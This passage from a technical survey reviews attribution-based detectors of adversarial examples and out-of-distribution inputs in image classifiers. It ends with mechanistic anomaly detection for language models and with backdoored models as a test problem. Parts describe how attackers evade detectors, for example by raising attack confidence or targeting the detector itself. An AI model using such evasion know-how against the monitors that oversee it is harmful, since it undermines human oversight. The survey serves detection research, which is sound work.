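Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, started with the image's pixels instead of the network's hidden neurons. They computed a leave-one-out score for each pixel, which is the change in the predicted class's probability when that pixel is set to zero. After a C&W attack, an image looked the same to a person, but its scores were much more spread out.

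They measured the spread with the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the pixels' scores. The standard deviation and a third measure worked almost as well. The simplest version of their detector flags an image when the interquartile range exceeds a threshold.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into a region where the network's decisions are unstable. Softmax may explain much of this, because it shrinks attribution scores when the network is confident, just as it shrinks gradients. With two classes, erasing a pixel that reduces the leading logit's advantage by 0.1 lowers the leading class's probability by 0.0007 if the advantage was 5, but by 0.025 if it was 0.2. The spread of the scores therefore partly measures how close the image is to the boundary between two classes.

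This also explains how an attacker can defeat the simple version. The C&W attack has a setting, called confidence, for how far the wrong class's logit must lead before the attack can stop. With a larger lead, erasing a pixel hardly changes the probability, and the attacked image's scores bunch together like those of a normal image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure failed on attacks with varied confidence, as did three activation-based detectors.

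### Attributing neurons to pixels

To repair this, they applied the same procedure to neurons in the middle of the network. For a neuron n with activation fₙ(x), the score of pixel i is

fₙ(x) − fₙ(x with pixel i set to zero)

Each neuron now has its own set of pixel scores and its own interquartile range. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the ranges into one anomaly score. Yang and colleagues reasoned that an attacked image starts out almost identical to the original and the network's representation of it drifts away layer by layer, so neurons in the middle layers may still show uncertainty when the output no longer does.

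The extra scores require no additional forward passes, because the network already computes its hidden activations when it produces an output. But the basic procedure takes a lot of compute. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so scoring each one separately takes 3,073 forward passes, and a photograph with 150,000 values would take about 150,000.

The SHAP signatures of Fidel and colleagues attribute the network's output to hidden neurons, so a neuron's score depends on what the network does with its activation afterwards. In ML-LOO, Yang and colleagues attribute each hidden neuron's activation to pixels, so the scores depend on how the network produced that activation. A neuron with no effect on the output would get a score of zero in a SHAP signature but could have widely spread pixel scores in ML-LOO.

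This difference affects whether attribution can add information. A layer's activations determine any attribution of the output to that layer, but they do not determine the input that produced them. A neuron that adds two pixel values has an activation of 3 for both (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), but its leave-one-out scores are 3 and 0 for the first image and 1.5 and 1.5 for the second. ML-LOO can therefore distinguish inputs that a detector using the same neurons' activations cannot.

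The repair only partly worked. Yang and colleagues made C&W attacks with a required lead chosen at random between 1 and 29, and used some of them to train ML-LOO and the activation-based detectors. On the rest, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.840 and the others had between 0.62 and 0.65. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, ML-LOO caught only a quarter of the attacks. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.988 on attacks with a required lead of 50, but only 0.711 on attacks with no required lead. A logistic regression may not suit this task, because it has a single weight per neuron and so can't flag both kinds of attack if low-confidence attacks have wider ranges than normal images and high-confidence attacks have narrower ones.

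### ML-LOO against activation-based detectors

Yang and colleagues also compared ML-LOO with three activation-based detectors on known attacks. The Mahalanobis detector combines distances from several layers. LID (local intrinsic dimension) uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the surrounding data spread in. KD+BU combines the density of normal data around the input with the network's uncertainty when some of its neurons are switched off at random.

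For each attack, they altered 2,000 images that the network had classified correctly, then used half of them for training and half for testing, along with the originals. The next table gives the AUROCs for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Three of the attacks have not appeared earlier. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between classes, JSMA changes a small number of pixels, and the Boundary attack uses only the network's predicted classes.

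| Attack | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.673 | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| PGD | 0.834 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 |
| C&W | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| Boundary | 0.676 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.997 |
| JSMA | 0.614 | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.981 |

ML-LOO was best on every attack but JSMA, and the gap was wider at low false-alarm rates. With 1% false alarms, it caught 86% of the C&W attacks, compared with 57% for Mahalanobis and 55% for LID. But on a DenseNet, a network with a different design, Mahalanobis did better than ML-LOO on four of the six attacks at the same false-alarm rate. It caught 62% of the Boundary attacks, twice as many as ML-LOO.

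These results show that ML-LOO was a strong detector in 2019, but not that attribution scores for the output detect attacks better than activations do. Yang and colleagues also tried a detector that used only the spread of integrated gradients for the output, and it did worse than LID and Mahalanobis, which use several layers. ML-LOO's advantage may come from using many layers, from running the network thousands of times on altered copies of the image, or from both.

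### Graphs of neuron activity

Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior*, treat the final layers of a classifier as a graph, with neurons as nodes and their connections as edges. They give each neuron four kinds of attribute:

- Impact is the neuron's share of its layer's total activation, minus the average share in the previous layer.
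- Influence is 1 if the neuron belongs to the group of most active neurons that together supply about half of the layer's activation, and 0 otherwise.
- Input proportion is the fraction of the neuron's inputs that are not zero.
- Specialization records how often the neuron is among the ten most active in its layer for images of a given class.

None of these formulas uses the network's output or its weights, so in the terms used here they are summaries of activations, although their names suggest attribution. The shares in a layer add up to 1, so their average is the same for every image, and the formula for impact redundantly subtracts this constant from the neuron's share. The reported values go down to −0.998, which this formula can't produce, so the program probably computed something else.

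A graph neural network, which combines each node's attributes with those of its neighbours, then decides whether the image is an attack. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues tested this detector on a classifier that labels breast tissue images as cancer or no cancer. The detector's accuracy was 88% on FGSM, 96% on PGD, 97% on the basic iterative method (BIM, a close relative of PGD) and 92% on all three together. On the same images, LID reached 68% to 69%, and the best of the three rival detectors, which uses statistics of the image itself, reached 80% to 81%. With influence as the only attribute, which amounts to a list of the most active neurons, the graph detector's accuracy on the three attacks together was still 91%.

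The figure for the three attacks combined may be too high. The combined dataset is the sum of the three separate ones, each of which includes the original images, so an image attacked in all three ways probably appears three times unaltered. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues do not say whether they kept these copies together when they split the data into training and test sets.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the data by input. Its graph covers the whole network except neurons with low activation. Each node holds summary statistics of a neuron's or channel's activation, and each edge holds the corresponding weight. The paper contrasts this with attribution methods such as LRP, which assign importance only after the network has produced its answer. But activations and weights are also used to compute attribution scores, so the detector could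 learn to combine them in a similar way.

When trained and tested on the same attack, NeuroTrace had an accuracy and an AUROC above 96% for each of six attacks on CIFAR-10. The tests used only 200 normal and 200 attacked images for each attack. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the largest change in the varied-confidence PGD attacks that Yang and colleagues used to test ML-LOO. Changes of that size are easy to see and may also be easier to detect.

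All detectors that use a network's internal values share a practical drawback. *GraphRectify* (2026), which is about transferring detectors between networks, points out that changing the network can alter both the number of the detector's inputs and their distribution. A detector trained on 640 scores from one ResNet can't take 1,280 scores from another network, and even a retrained network of the same size would give each neuron a different role. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses features of the image instead.

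### Explanations of the input

Several detectors use attribution scores for pixels and ignore hidden neurons. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2019) computed pixel scores with a combination of SHAP and integrated gradients for 10,000 pairs of normal and attacked photographs. A logistic regression trained on these scores detected attacks with about 99% accuracy, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with more than 99.8%. The test was narrow because all the attacks were versions of BIM with the same limit on pixel changes.

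Saito and Wang found that attacked images had *smaller* pixel scores than normal ones, while Yang and colleagues found that theirs had a larger spread. The methods and attacks differ, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but they suggest that attacks have no single signature that holds for every attribution method. In Saito and Wang's main example, the network was 99% confident about both the normal image and the attacked one, so confidence could not have revealed the attack in that case. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) describes a similar decline in scores for networks that recognise types of radio signal. As a PGD attack became stronger, the Shapley values of the signal's data points fell, and more of them became negative.

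*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to expect pixel explanations to reveal attacks. Many attacks alter an image step by step, and the change to each pixel depends on the gradient of the target class with respect to that pixel. That gradient is also the simplest explanation of the network's output. Attackers limit how much the pixels change but normally don't limit how much the gradients change, so the gradients may change more noticeably than the image.

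X-Ensemble produces four explanations of each image: plain gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals. Four networks each take one explanation as input, and a fifth takes the image itself. A random forest combines their outputs. If it labels the image an attack, the system adds noise to some of the pixels with the highest scores and classifies the image again.

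Wang and colleagues report results for each of the five networks and for the whole ensemble, so readers can see what the explanations add to the image. The following AUROCs are for CIFAR-10, with attackers who know the classifier but not the detector. DDN is another attack that keeps the L2 distance small.

| Attack | Image only | Guided backpropagation | LRP | Mahalanobis on activations | Ensemble |
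|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| C&W | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| DDN | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

For FGSM and PGD, the explanations were unnecessary, because a network could detect these attacks from the image alone. For DeepFool and C&W, which make smaller changes, guided backpropagation worked much better than the image and somewhat better than Mahalanobis distance on activations. This is good evidence that explanations can help detect subtle attacks, although the comparison with activations is not quite fair, because a neural network was trained on the explanations while the activations were given only a simple distance score.

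The advantage shrank when the attacker had to create the images on a substitute network. The ensemble's AUROC for the DeepFool, C&W and DDN attacks on CIFAR-10 was then between 0.79 and 0.82. For one version of DDN, the network given only the image scored 0.89 and the ensemble 0.82.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the detectors. Between 63% and 98% of the images designed to fool one of the five networks did so, and 26% to 45% also fooled the ensemble. Only about a tenth of those fooled the classifier too, but the attacker seems to have targeted only the detector. An attacker who targeted both the detector and the classifier might succeed more often.

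### Masking the most important pixels

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use attribution scores without training a detector on attacks. They score each pixel with integrated gradients, black out the highest-scoring pixels and run the classifier again. If the label changes, they treat the image as suspect. They argue that an attack has to rely on a few very influential pixels, while a normal image contains plenty of evidence for its class beyond those pixels.

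On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of 71% to 76% of the images attacked with FGSM or PGD, 95% for DeepFool and 97% for C&W. DeepFool and C&W stop close to the boundary between classes, where almost any disturbance may change the label. The method worked best on adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers that make a network label the image as, for example, a toaster. At least 98% of those images changed label, because most of the masked pixels lay in the patch.

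But the same masking changed the label of 33% of normal photographs, which would all be false alarms. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels reduced this to 18%, still far too high for ordinary use. Jha and colleagues had a similar problem with MNIST, where masking the top 20% changed the label of 19% of normal digits and 53% to 72% of attacked ones. AmI, an earlier detector for face recognition, also compares the network's predictions before and after an intervention, but it adjusts neurons instead of pixels. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) found that AmI's performance depends too heavily on its settings.

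*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) provides a guarantee instead of a detection rate. It applies to classifiers that vote among predictions, each based on a random group of the input's features. An attacker who changes a few features can alter only the votes of groups that contain at least one of them. Changing the overall result requires altering many votes, which makes the changed features important to the new answer. For a given limit on the number of changed features, the method therefore guarantees that at least a certain number of them will be among the features with the highest attribution scores. This can show an analyst where to look in an attacked input, but it can't be used to tell whether an input has been attacked.

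## Scoring out-of-distribution inputs without examples of anomalies

Developers can generate adversarial examples on demand, but they can't collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input a classifier will receive. Chhetri and colleagues give the example of a network trained on common findings in endoscopy images that is then shown a rare disease, such as a gastrointestinal stromal tumour. Many OOD detectors therefore learn only from normal data and flag whatever departs from it. The detectors described here also leave the classifier unchanged, so a hospital could add one to a network already in use.

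### NERO

To prepare NERO, Chhetri and colleagues use the LRP-0 rule to compute the relevance of every penultimate neuron for each training image. They reduce these signatures to their principal components and average them within each class, which gives one centroid per class. For a new image, they apply the same projection and measure the distance to the nearest centroid. The full anomaly score is

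S = (D + λ|r_β|) × F

Here D is the Euclidean distance to the nearest centroid, and r_β is the relevance that LRP-0 assigns to the final layer's biases. The constant λ makes these two terms equally large on average over the training data. F sums the normalised activations of the k neurons least relevant to this image, so that the most relevant neurons do not mask their signals.

An ordinary distance depends on the scale of each neuron's score, so relevance can change the result here, as it could not with a full Mahalanobis distance. How it changes the result depends on which output LRP-0 explains. If it explains the logits, each logit cancels the sum that the rule divides by, which leaves

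rⱼ = aⱼ × Σ_c w_jc and r_β = Σ_c b_c

where w_jc is the neuron's weight towards class c and b_c is that class's bias. The fixed weight Σ_c w_jc would be a poor guide to importance. A neuron with weight 3 towards one class and −3 towards another is very useful for telling the two apart, but its weights add up to zero, so its relevance would always be zero. The usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so nothing in training makes these sums informative.

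The bias term would also be a constant, which could not help to separate OOD images from normal ones as Chhetri and colleagues report, so the "network predictions" that they explain are more likely to be probabilities. If the network is almost certain of class c, which has the logit z_c, the formulas become approximately

rⱼ = aⱼw_jc / z_c and r_β = b_c / z_c

A neuron's relevance is its share of the leading logit. Doubling every activation roughly doubles the logit too, so the shares hardly change. NERO therefore ignores most of the variation in the overall size of the activations, which Müller and Hein found to be a nuisance for Mahalanobis detectors. The bias term, however, effectively measures the size of the leading logit, which MaxLogit, an older detector, uses directly. A bias of 0.1 has a 1% share of a logit of 10 and a 2.5% share of a logit of 4, so the term grows as the leading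 logit shrinks.

Some of NERO's performance could thus come from normalising the activations, from the logits or from the factor F, rather than from the pattern of relevance. Chhetri and colleagues varied the number of neurons in F and found that this number mattered little over a broad range. They do not report running the same procedure on raw activations, a comparison that would have shown what relevance adds.

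### Results on endoscopy images

Chhetri and colleagues tested NERO on two public collections of endoscopy images. Kvasir-v2 has eight classes of 1,000 images each. They trained classifiers on images of three healthy landmarks, kept 600 of those images for testing, and treated the other five classes as OOD. For GastroVision, they treated 11 classes of normal findings as in-distribution and 16 classes of diseases and treatments as OOD. The classifiers were ResNet-18 and DeiT, a vision transformer.

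The paper doesn't state which class FPR95 treats as positive, but the metric must be the share of OOD images that the detector accepted as normal. Every rate for Kvasir-v2 is a multiple of 0.02%, which fits a share of the 5,000 OOD images but not of the 600 normal ones.

The table gives the AUROC followed by the FPR95 for NERO and four of the ten methods it was compared with. ODIN slightly changes each image to increase the network's confidence, then measures that confidence. ViM combines the logits with the part of the activations that lies outside the main directions of the normal data. NECO measures how much of the activations lies along those directions.

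| Detector | Kvasir-v2, ResNet-18 | Kvasir-v2, DeiT | GastroVision, ResNet-18 | GastroVision, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.918, 35.4% | 0.884, 36.4% | 0.698, 79.3% | 0.734, 83.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.841, 54.1% | 0.945, 21.9% | 0.659, 89.7% | 0.757, 81.4% |
| ViM | 0.906, 41.1% | 0.939, 24.4% | 0.727, 77.0% | 0.767, 78.4% |
| NECO | 0.896, 47.9% | 0.883, 37.6% | 0.798, 71.6% | 0.770, 81.9% |
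| NERO | 0.908, 28.8% | 0.927, 19.0% | 0.760, 74.3% | 0.820, 76.7% |

NERO had the best FPR95 in three of the four settings but the best AUROC in only one. With DeiT on Kvasir-v2, NERO accepted 18.96% of the OOD images (948), compared with 21.86% (1,093) for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis had the higher AUROC, so it must have done better at other thresholds. The FPR95 threshold rejects only 30 normal images, so small differences in FPR95 are unreliable.

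With ResNet-18 on GastroVision, NECO beat NERO on both measures. Even the best detector on this dataset accepted more than 70% of the OOD images, far too many for a clinic to rely on it.

### An earlier detector built on relevance

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) used neuron-level relevance for OOD detection two years before NERO, with a method called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). Chhetri and colleagues nevertheless present NERO as the first method to do this, and their paper does not compare it with PCX.

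PCX also starts by computing the relevance of each neuron in a layer for every training image. Dreyer and colleagues then fit a Gaussian mixture to each class, where NERO uses a single centroid. The mixture describes the class as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical way in which the network arrives at that class. One prototype for "flamingo", for example, represents birds standing in water. A new image gets a low anomaly score if its relevance scores are likely under the mixture for the predicted class. A simpler version, PCX-E, uses the Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype of that class, which is very close to the core of NERO. NERO adds the projection to principal components, the bias term and the factor F.

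Dreyer and colleagues also compared relevance with activations in the same procedure. They fitted mixtures to ImageNet classes and tested whether the mixtures could recognise images of related classes as outliers, such as one kind of cat among another. On three networks, the AUROC averaged over several layers was 0.71 to 0.83 for LRP relevance and 0.54 to 0.61 for activations. This is a large advantage, but the test suits relevance unusually well. The network had been trained to tell these classes apart, and relevance is computed backwards from a class score, so it can carry the network's decision into earlier layers. Checking which class the network predicted would probably have exposed most of the outliers, but this check would not help in the same way with an object that belongs to none of the classes.

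One OOD test used networks trained to recognise bird species, with photographs of scenes, textures and other objects as the OOD images. The average AUROC was 0.980 for PCX and 0.971 for PCX-E, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence and 0.808 for Mahalanobis distance. Much of the gap between PCX and Mahalanobis comes from one set of scenes, on which Mahalanobis scored as low as 0.169. Without that set, the averages are 0.974 for PCX and 0.917 for Mahalanobis. The main comparison has no version of PCX fitted to activations, so part of the remaining gap may come from the mixtures rather than from the attributions. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PCX did slightly worse on average than the energy score, log Σ_c exp(z_c), which uses only the logits.

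PCX can also show why it missed an anomaly. It accepted a blurred indoor scene as a "Windsor tie" because a neuron that responds to blur was highly relevant to both the scene and the prototype. The mistake revealed a flaw in the classifier, which had learned to associate blur with ties because many training photographs of ties had low resolution.

### Whether gradients are needed

Other OOD detectors use gradients without computing a full attribution signature. GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), measures how strongly the final layer's weights would have to change to make the network's probabilities more even. It takes the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between a uniform distribution over the C classes and the network's output. The gradient for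 the weight from neuron j to class c is

aⱼ × (p_c − 1/C)

Adding up the absolute values over all neurons and classes gives a product of two sums:

(Σⱼ |aⱼ|) × (Σ_c |p_c − 1/C|)

The first sum is the overall size of the penultimate activations, and the second measures confidence. Both tend to be higher for normal images.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that this product explains GradNorm's success and that gradients contribute nothing else. Both sums are available after an ordinary forward pass. On six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.906, while the confidence term alone reached 0.935. The size of the activations did help on ImageNet, where multiplying it by the energy score gave an average AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm, and was better on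 all four OOD datasets.

They also tested an earlier explanation that unfamiliar images produce large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle them. If this were right, gradients from the whole network should work better than gradients from the final layer. In most of their comparisons, final-layer gradients did about as well or better. They then designed a score for which the network would have to fit the new image together with examples of the known classes. Its AUROC was 0.925 with final-layer gradients and 0.787 with gradients from every layer.

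Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information these methods do not extract. Their algebra applies to the final layer, where a gradient is a simple product. Gradients with respect to earlier activations also depend on which later neurons are active, so methods that use them need a separate test.

### Abnormal attribution gradients

*GAIA* (2023) proposes two such methods. Both use attribution gradients, which are the slopes of an output with respect to the activations in a hidden layer. In a convolutional network, each channel applies the same filter at every location in the image, so it has one activation and one gradient per location.

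The first method, GAIA-Z, counts gradients that are not zero. For each channel k, it computes

ε_k = (number of locations where ∂z_c/∂a ≠ 0) / (number of locations)

for the predicted class c. The anomaly score is the square root of the sum of ε_k² over all channels and layers. In a ReLU network, an activation has a zero gradient if every path from it to the output runs through an inactive neuron. GAIA-Z therefore summarises which parts of the later network are switched on. OOD images had far fewer zeros than normal ones, which *GAIA* interprets as a sign that the network cannot settle on a few important features.

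The second method, GAIA-A, averages each channel's gradients over all locations. It handles the path from the channel to the last feature map separately from the path from there to the output, then combines them:

ε_k = |average gradient up to the last feature map| / √|average gradient from there to the output|

GAIA-A computes attributions for the sum of log p_c over all classes. Apart from a constant factor and a shift, this sum is GradNorm's divergence with the sign reversed, so GAIA-A also contains a measure of the network's confidence.

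With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, GAIA-Z accepted 3.3% of OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 26.4% for the best of nine earlier methods. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 29.1% and 74.5%. But its performance depended heavily on the network and the type of anomaly. When a different network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on TinyImageNet photographs of everyday objects, GAIA-Z accepted 87% of them. Its AUROC was 0.734, below the 0.778 of plain softmax confidence.

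On ImageNet, GAIA-A was the better of the two, with an AUROC of 0.919. Two detectors that modify activations did slightly better, ASH with 0.934 and RankFeat with 0.922. GAIA-A needs no tuning, whereas ASH is sensitive to its settings. GAIA-A's AUROC dropped to 0.846 with only the gradients up to the last feature map, and to 0.845 with only the gradients from that map to the output. It dropped to 0.781 when GAIA-A explained only the predicted class.

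These results bear on the dispute over gradients because *GAIA* used the same ImageNet classifier and four OOD datasets as Igoe and colleagues. Its comparison includes ExGrad, a gradient score that Igoe and colleagues devised for their analysis and that reached only 0.694, but omits the gradient-free product they recommended, which reached 0.879. With a different measure of activation size, that product reached 0.917, almost the same as GAIA-A, although Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the measure using the test images. Hidden-layer gradients may therefore add something on ImageNet, but their advantage over a well-chosen gradient-free score is small or nil.

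### Neuron activation coverage

*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) borrows an idea from software testing, where code that tests rarely run is more likely to contain undiscovered bugs. It treats a neuron's state as suspicious if normal training images rarely produce it.

They define the state of neuron j as

sⱼ = σ(aⱼ × ∂D/∂aⱼ)

where D is the same divergence from a uniform distribution that GradNorm uses, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The product inside σ can be written as

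Σ_c (aⱼ × ∂z_c/∂aⱼ) × (p_c − 1/C)

The first bracket is gradient times activation for the logit of class c, and the second compares the network's probability for that class with an even split across all classes. A neuron's state therefore depends on its activation, its influence on the output and the network's confidence.

From the training images, Liu and colleagues make a histogram of each neuron's states, which gives a density κⱼ(s) for any state s. The coverage of a state is

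min(κⱼ(s), r) / r

where r is the density at which a state counts as fully normal. If r is 0.5, a state with density 0.1 has a coverage of 0.2, and any state with density 0.5 or more has a coverage of 1. The detector averages coverage over the neurons in a layer, adds up the averages for several layers, and flags images with a low total.

This takes little data, and 1,000 training images were enough for the ResNets. But the detector evaluates each neuron separately. If two neurons are normally active or inactive together, an image that activates only one of them is unusual, even though each neuron's state is common. Mahalanobis distance would detect the unusual combination.

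Liu and colleagues compared coverage with 21 other methods on OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Coverage had an average AUROC of 0.946 on CIFAR-10, against 0.935 for ViM, and 0.870 on CIFAR-100, against 0.829 for the best of the other methods, a variant of Mahalanobis distance. In the CIFAR-100 tests, however, coverage did worse than the Mahalanobis variant on photographs of places, scoring 0.731 against 0.834.

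On ImageNet, coverage led because it performed consistently across networks. When the OOD images were photographs of plants and animals, ASH did slightly better than coverage with a ResNet-50 (0.971 against 0.965), and the Mahalanobis variant did better with a vision transformer (0.961 against 0.937). But ASH fell to 0.506 on the transformer, and the Mahalanobis variant fell to 0.872 on the ResNet, so coverage had the best average over the two. Liu and colleagues chose coverage's settings using the benchmark's validation data, which include some OOD images, so the method did rely on examples of anomalies to a small extent.

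### Selecting important neurons

Ahn, Park and Kim (2023), in *LINe*, use attribution in advance to decide which neurons the detector should consider. For each class, they compute the average contribution of every penultimate neuron over the training images of that class:

C_jc = average of |aⱼ × ∂z_c/∂aⱼ|

They describe this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it does not average over combinations of neurons. At this layer, it is the size of the change in the logit when the neuron's activation is set to zero.

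The classifier first predicts a class for the new image. LINe then caps every activation at a threshold and zeroes out the neurons and weights that are less important for that class. It recomputes the logits from what remains and uses their energy score to judge whether the image is out-of-distribution. LINe doesn't need to compute attribution scores for the new image.

The clipping is based on the observation that normal ImageNet images activated most neurons in the penultimate layer, while OOD images activated fewer. Clipping stops a few very active neurons from dominating the score, so it reflects more closely how many neurons responded. This is compatible with GAIA-Z's reliance on OOD images having *more* non-zero gradients, because a penultimate neuron counts as active if its channel responds anywhere in the image, whereas GAIA-Z counts every location separately.

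LINe accepted 20.7% of OOD images on ImageNet, compared with 27.3% for a combination of two earlier methods, ReAct and DICE. ReAct introduced the clipping and DICE the removal of unimportant weights. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100 (35.7% against 49.6%) and narrower on CIFAR-10 (14.7% against 16.5%). The ablation on ImageNet shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | OOD images accepted |
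|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 58.4% |
| With pruning of neurons and weights, no clipping | 44.9% |
| With clipping only | 35.4% |
| With clipping and pruning of neurons | 26.9% |
| With clipping and pruning of weights | 23.2% |
| Full LINe | 20.7% |

Clipping, which doesn't use attribution, accounts for 23 of the 38 percentage points. The version with clipping and weight pruning resembles ReAct with DICE, except that it ranks weights by their contribution to each class. The two differ by about 4 points, which is the closest estimate of what the attribution scores add. Tuning has at least as large an effect. Ahn and colleagues compared 25 pruning settings on OOD test images and used the best one for the full version of LINe. The next best setting accepted 24.4% of the images.

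### How an anomaly's appearance affects its score

All these averages depend on which anomalies the researchers chose. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on images of skin lesions that also contained ink marks or colour charts. The classifiers had been trained to label lesions as malignant or benign using images without either. Most detectors did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to a lesion. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

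The name refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. The result is surprising because researchers usually assume that anomalies are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data.

To check that the colour itself was responsible, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts and kept the texture. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-like colours. They also trained classifiers on chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, it became better at detecting dark squares.

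Detectors based on hidden-layer features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC on the dissimilar colours in the skin images, compared with 1.5 points for detectors based on the output or the penultimate layer. Anthony and colleagues found that colour changes tended to lie along directions in which the activations of normal images vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to these directions, so it can stay small even when the colour changes a lot. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors, but identifying them required examples of coloured artefacts, which a developer may not have.

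These failures also matter for diagnosis, because the classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink. There is less evidence about red ink, since only 22 of the images had red ink alone.

The study also retested several of the detectors described above. The next table gives their AUROCs on the skin images with a ResNet-18, and those of two activation-based detectors. KNN measures an input's distance to the nearest training images.

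| Detector | Red ink | Ink in other colours | Charts in lesion-like colours | Charts in other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCX | 0.756 | 0.648 | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| GAIA-A | 0.689 | 0.656 | 0.506 | 0.477 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.396 | 0.373 | 0.539 | 0.530 |
| GradNorm | 0.756 | 0.724 | 0.751 | 0.714 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| KNN | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |

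PCX lost 11 points between red ink and the other colours, while Mahalanobis distance lost 13. Attribution therefore did not make the colour effect worse, even though it plays down whatever the classifier ignores. Relevance did not give PCX a clear advantage either, since the two methods had similar results in every column.

GAIA-A and neuron activation coverage did much worse than in their original tests, and coverage gave images with ink *more* normal scores than images without it. The comparison favoured Mahalanobis and KNN over both methods, because Anthony and colleagues reported the best of 66 layers for Mahalanobis and the best of 330 settings for KNN for each kind of artefact. They ran coverage with a single setting on a single layer, whereas Liu and colleagues combine several layers and tune the settings. GAIA-A has no settings to tune, so a lack of tuning does not explain its poor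 results. On a vision transformer, its AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.37 for both ink and charts. *GAIA* had warned that the method works poorly on transformers. Anthony and colleagues did not test LINe, but ReAct and DICE reached only 0.51 and 0.59 on charts in lesion-like colours.

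## Attribution features in language models

The detectors above flag images that differ from normal ones. A language model can give a plausible answer to an ordinary question, yet arrive at that answer in an unusual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) sets out the problem of detecting such cases. It was written by Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or finding out what a model has learned that its answers may not reveal.

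### Ordinary outputs from unusual processes

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In a trusted set of cases, whenever the model predicts images of the diamond, the diamond stays in the vault. In a new case, the model may predict the same images because a robber will swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The model's computation might still differ from the trusted cases, because it has to include the effects of the fake or the tampering.

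Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that arises from a different internal process than the outputs on trusted data do. In Christiano's formulation, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output for input x, such as how safe the diamond appears, and E[f] is its average over the trusted data. An explanation of the model's workings should account for the variation in f on those data. For a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference

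f(x*) − E[f]

the same explanation covers. An unusual input is not an anomaly in this sense if the model handles it in the usual way, while an innocuous input is one if the model handles it in a new way.

Attribution methods also split the difference between an output and a reference among the output's causes, and ARC describes its goal as a nonlinear form of attribution. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so it could not test its method on a real model. Researchers can already compute attribution scores, which are a crude substitute.

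ARC suggested backdoors as a test problem because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms and anyone can check whether a detector tells them apart. In a harder version, the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

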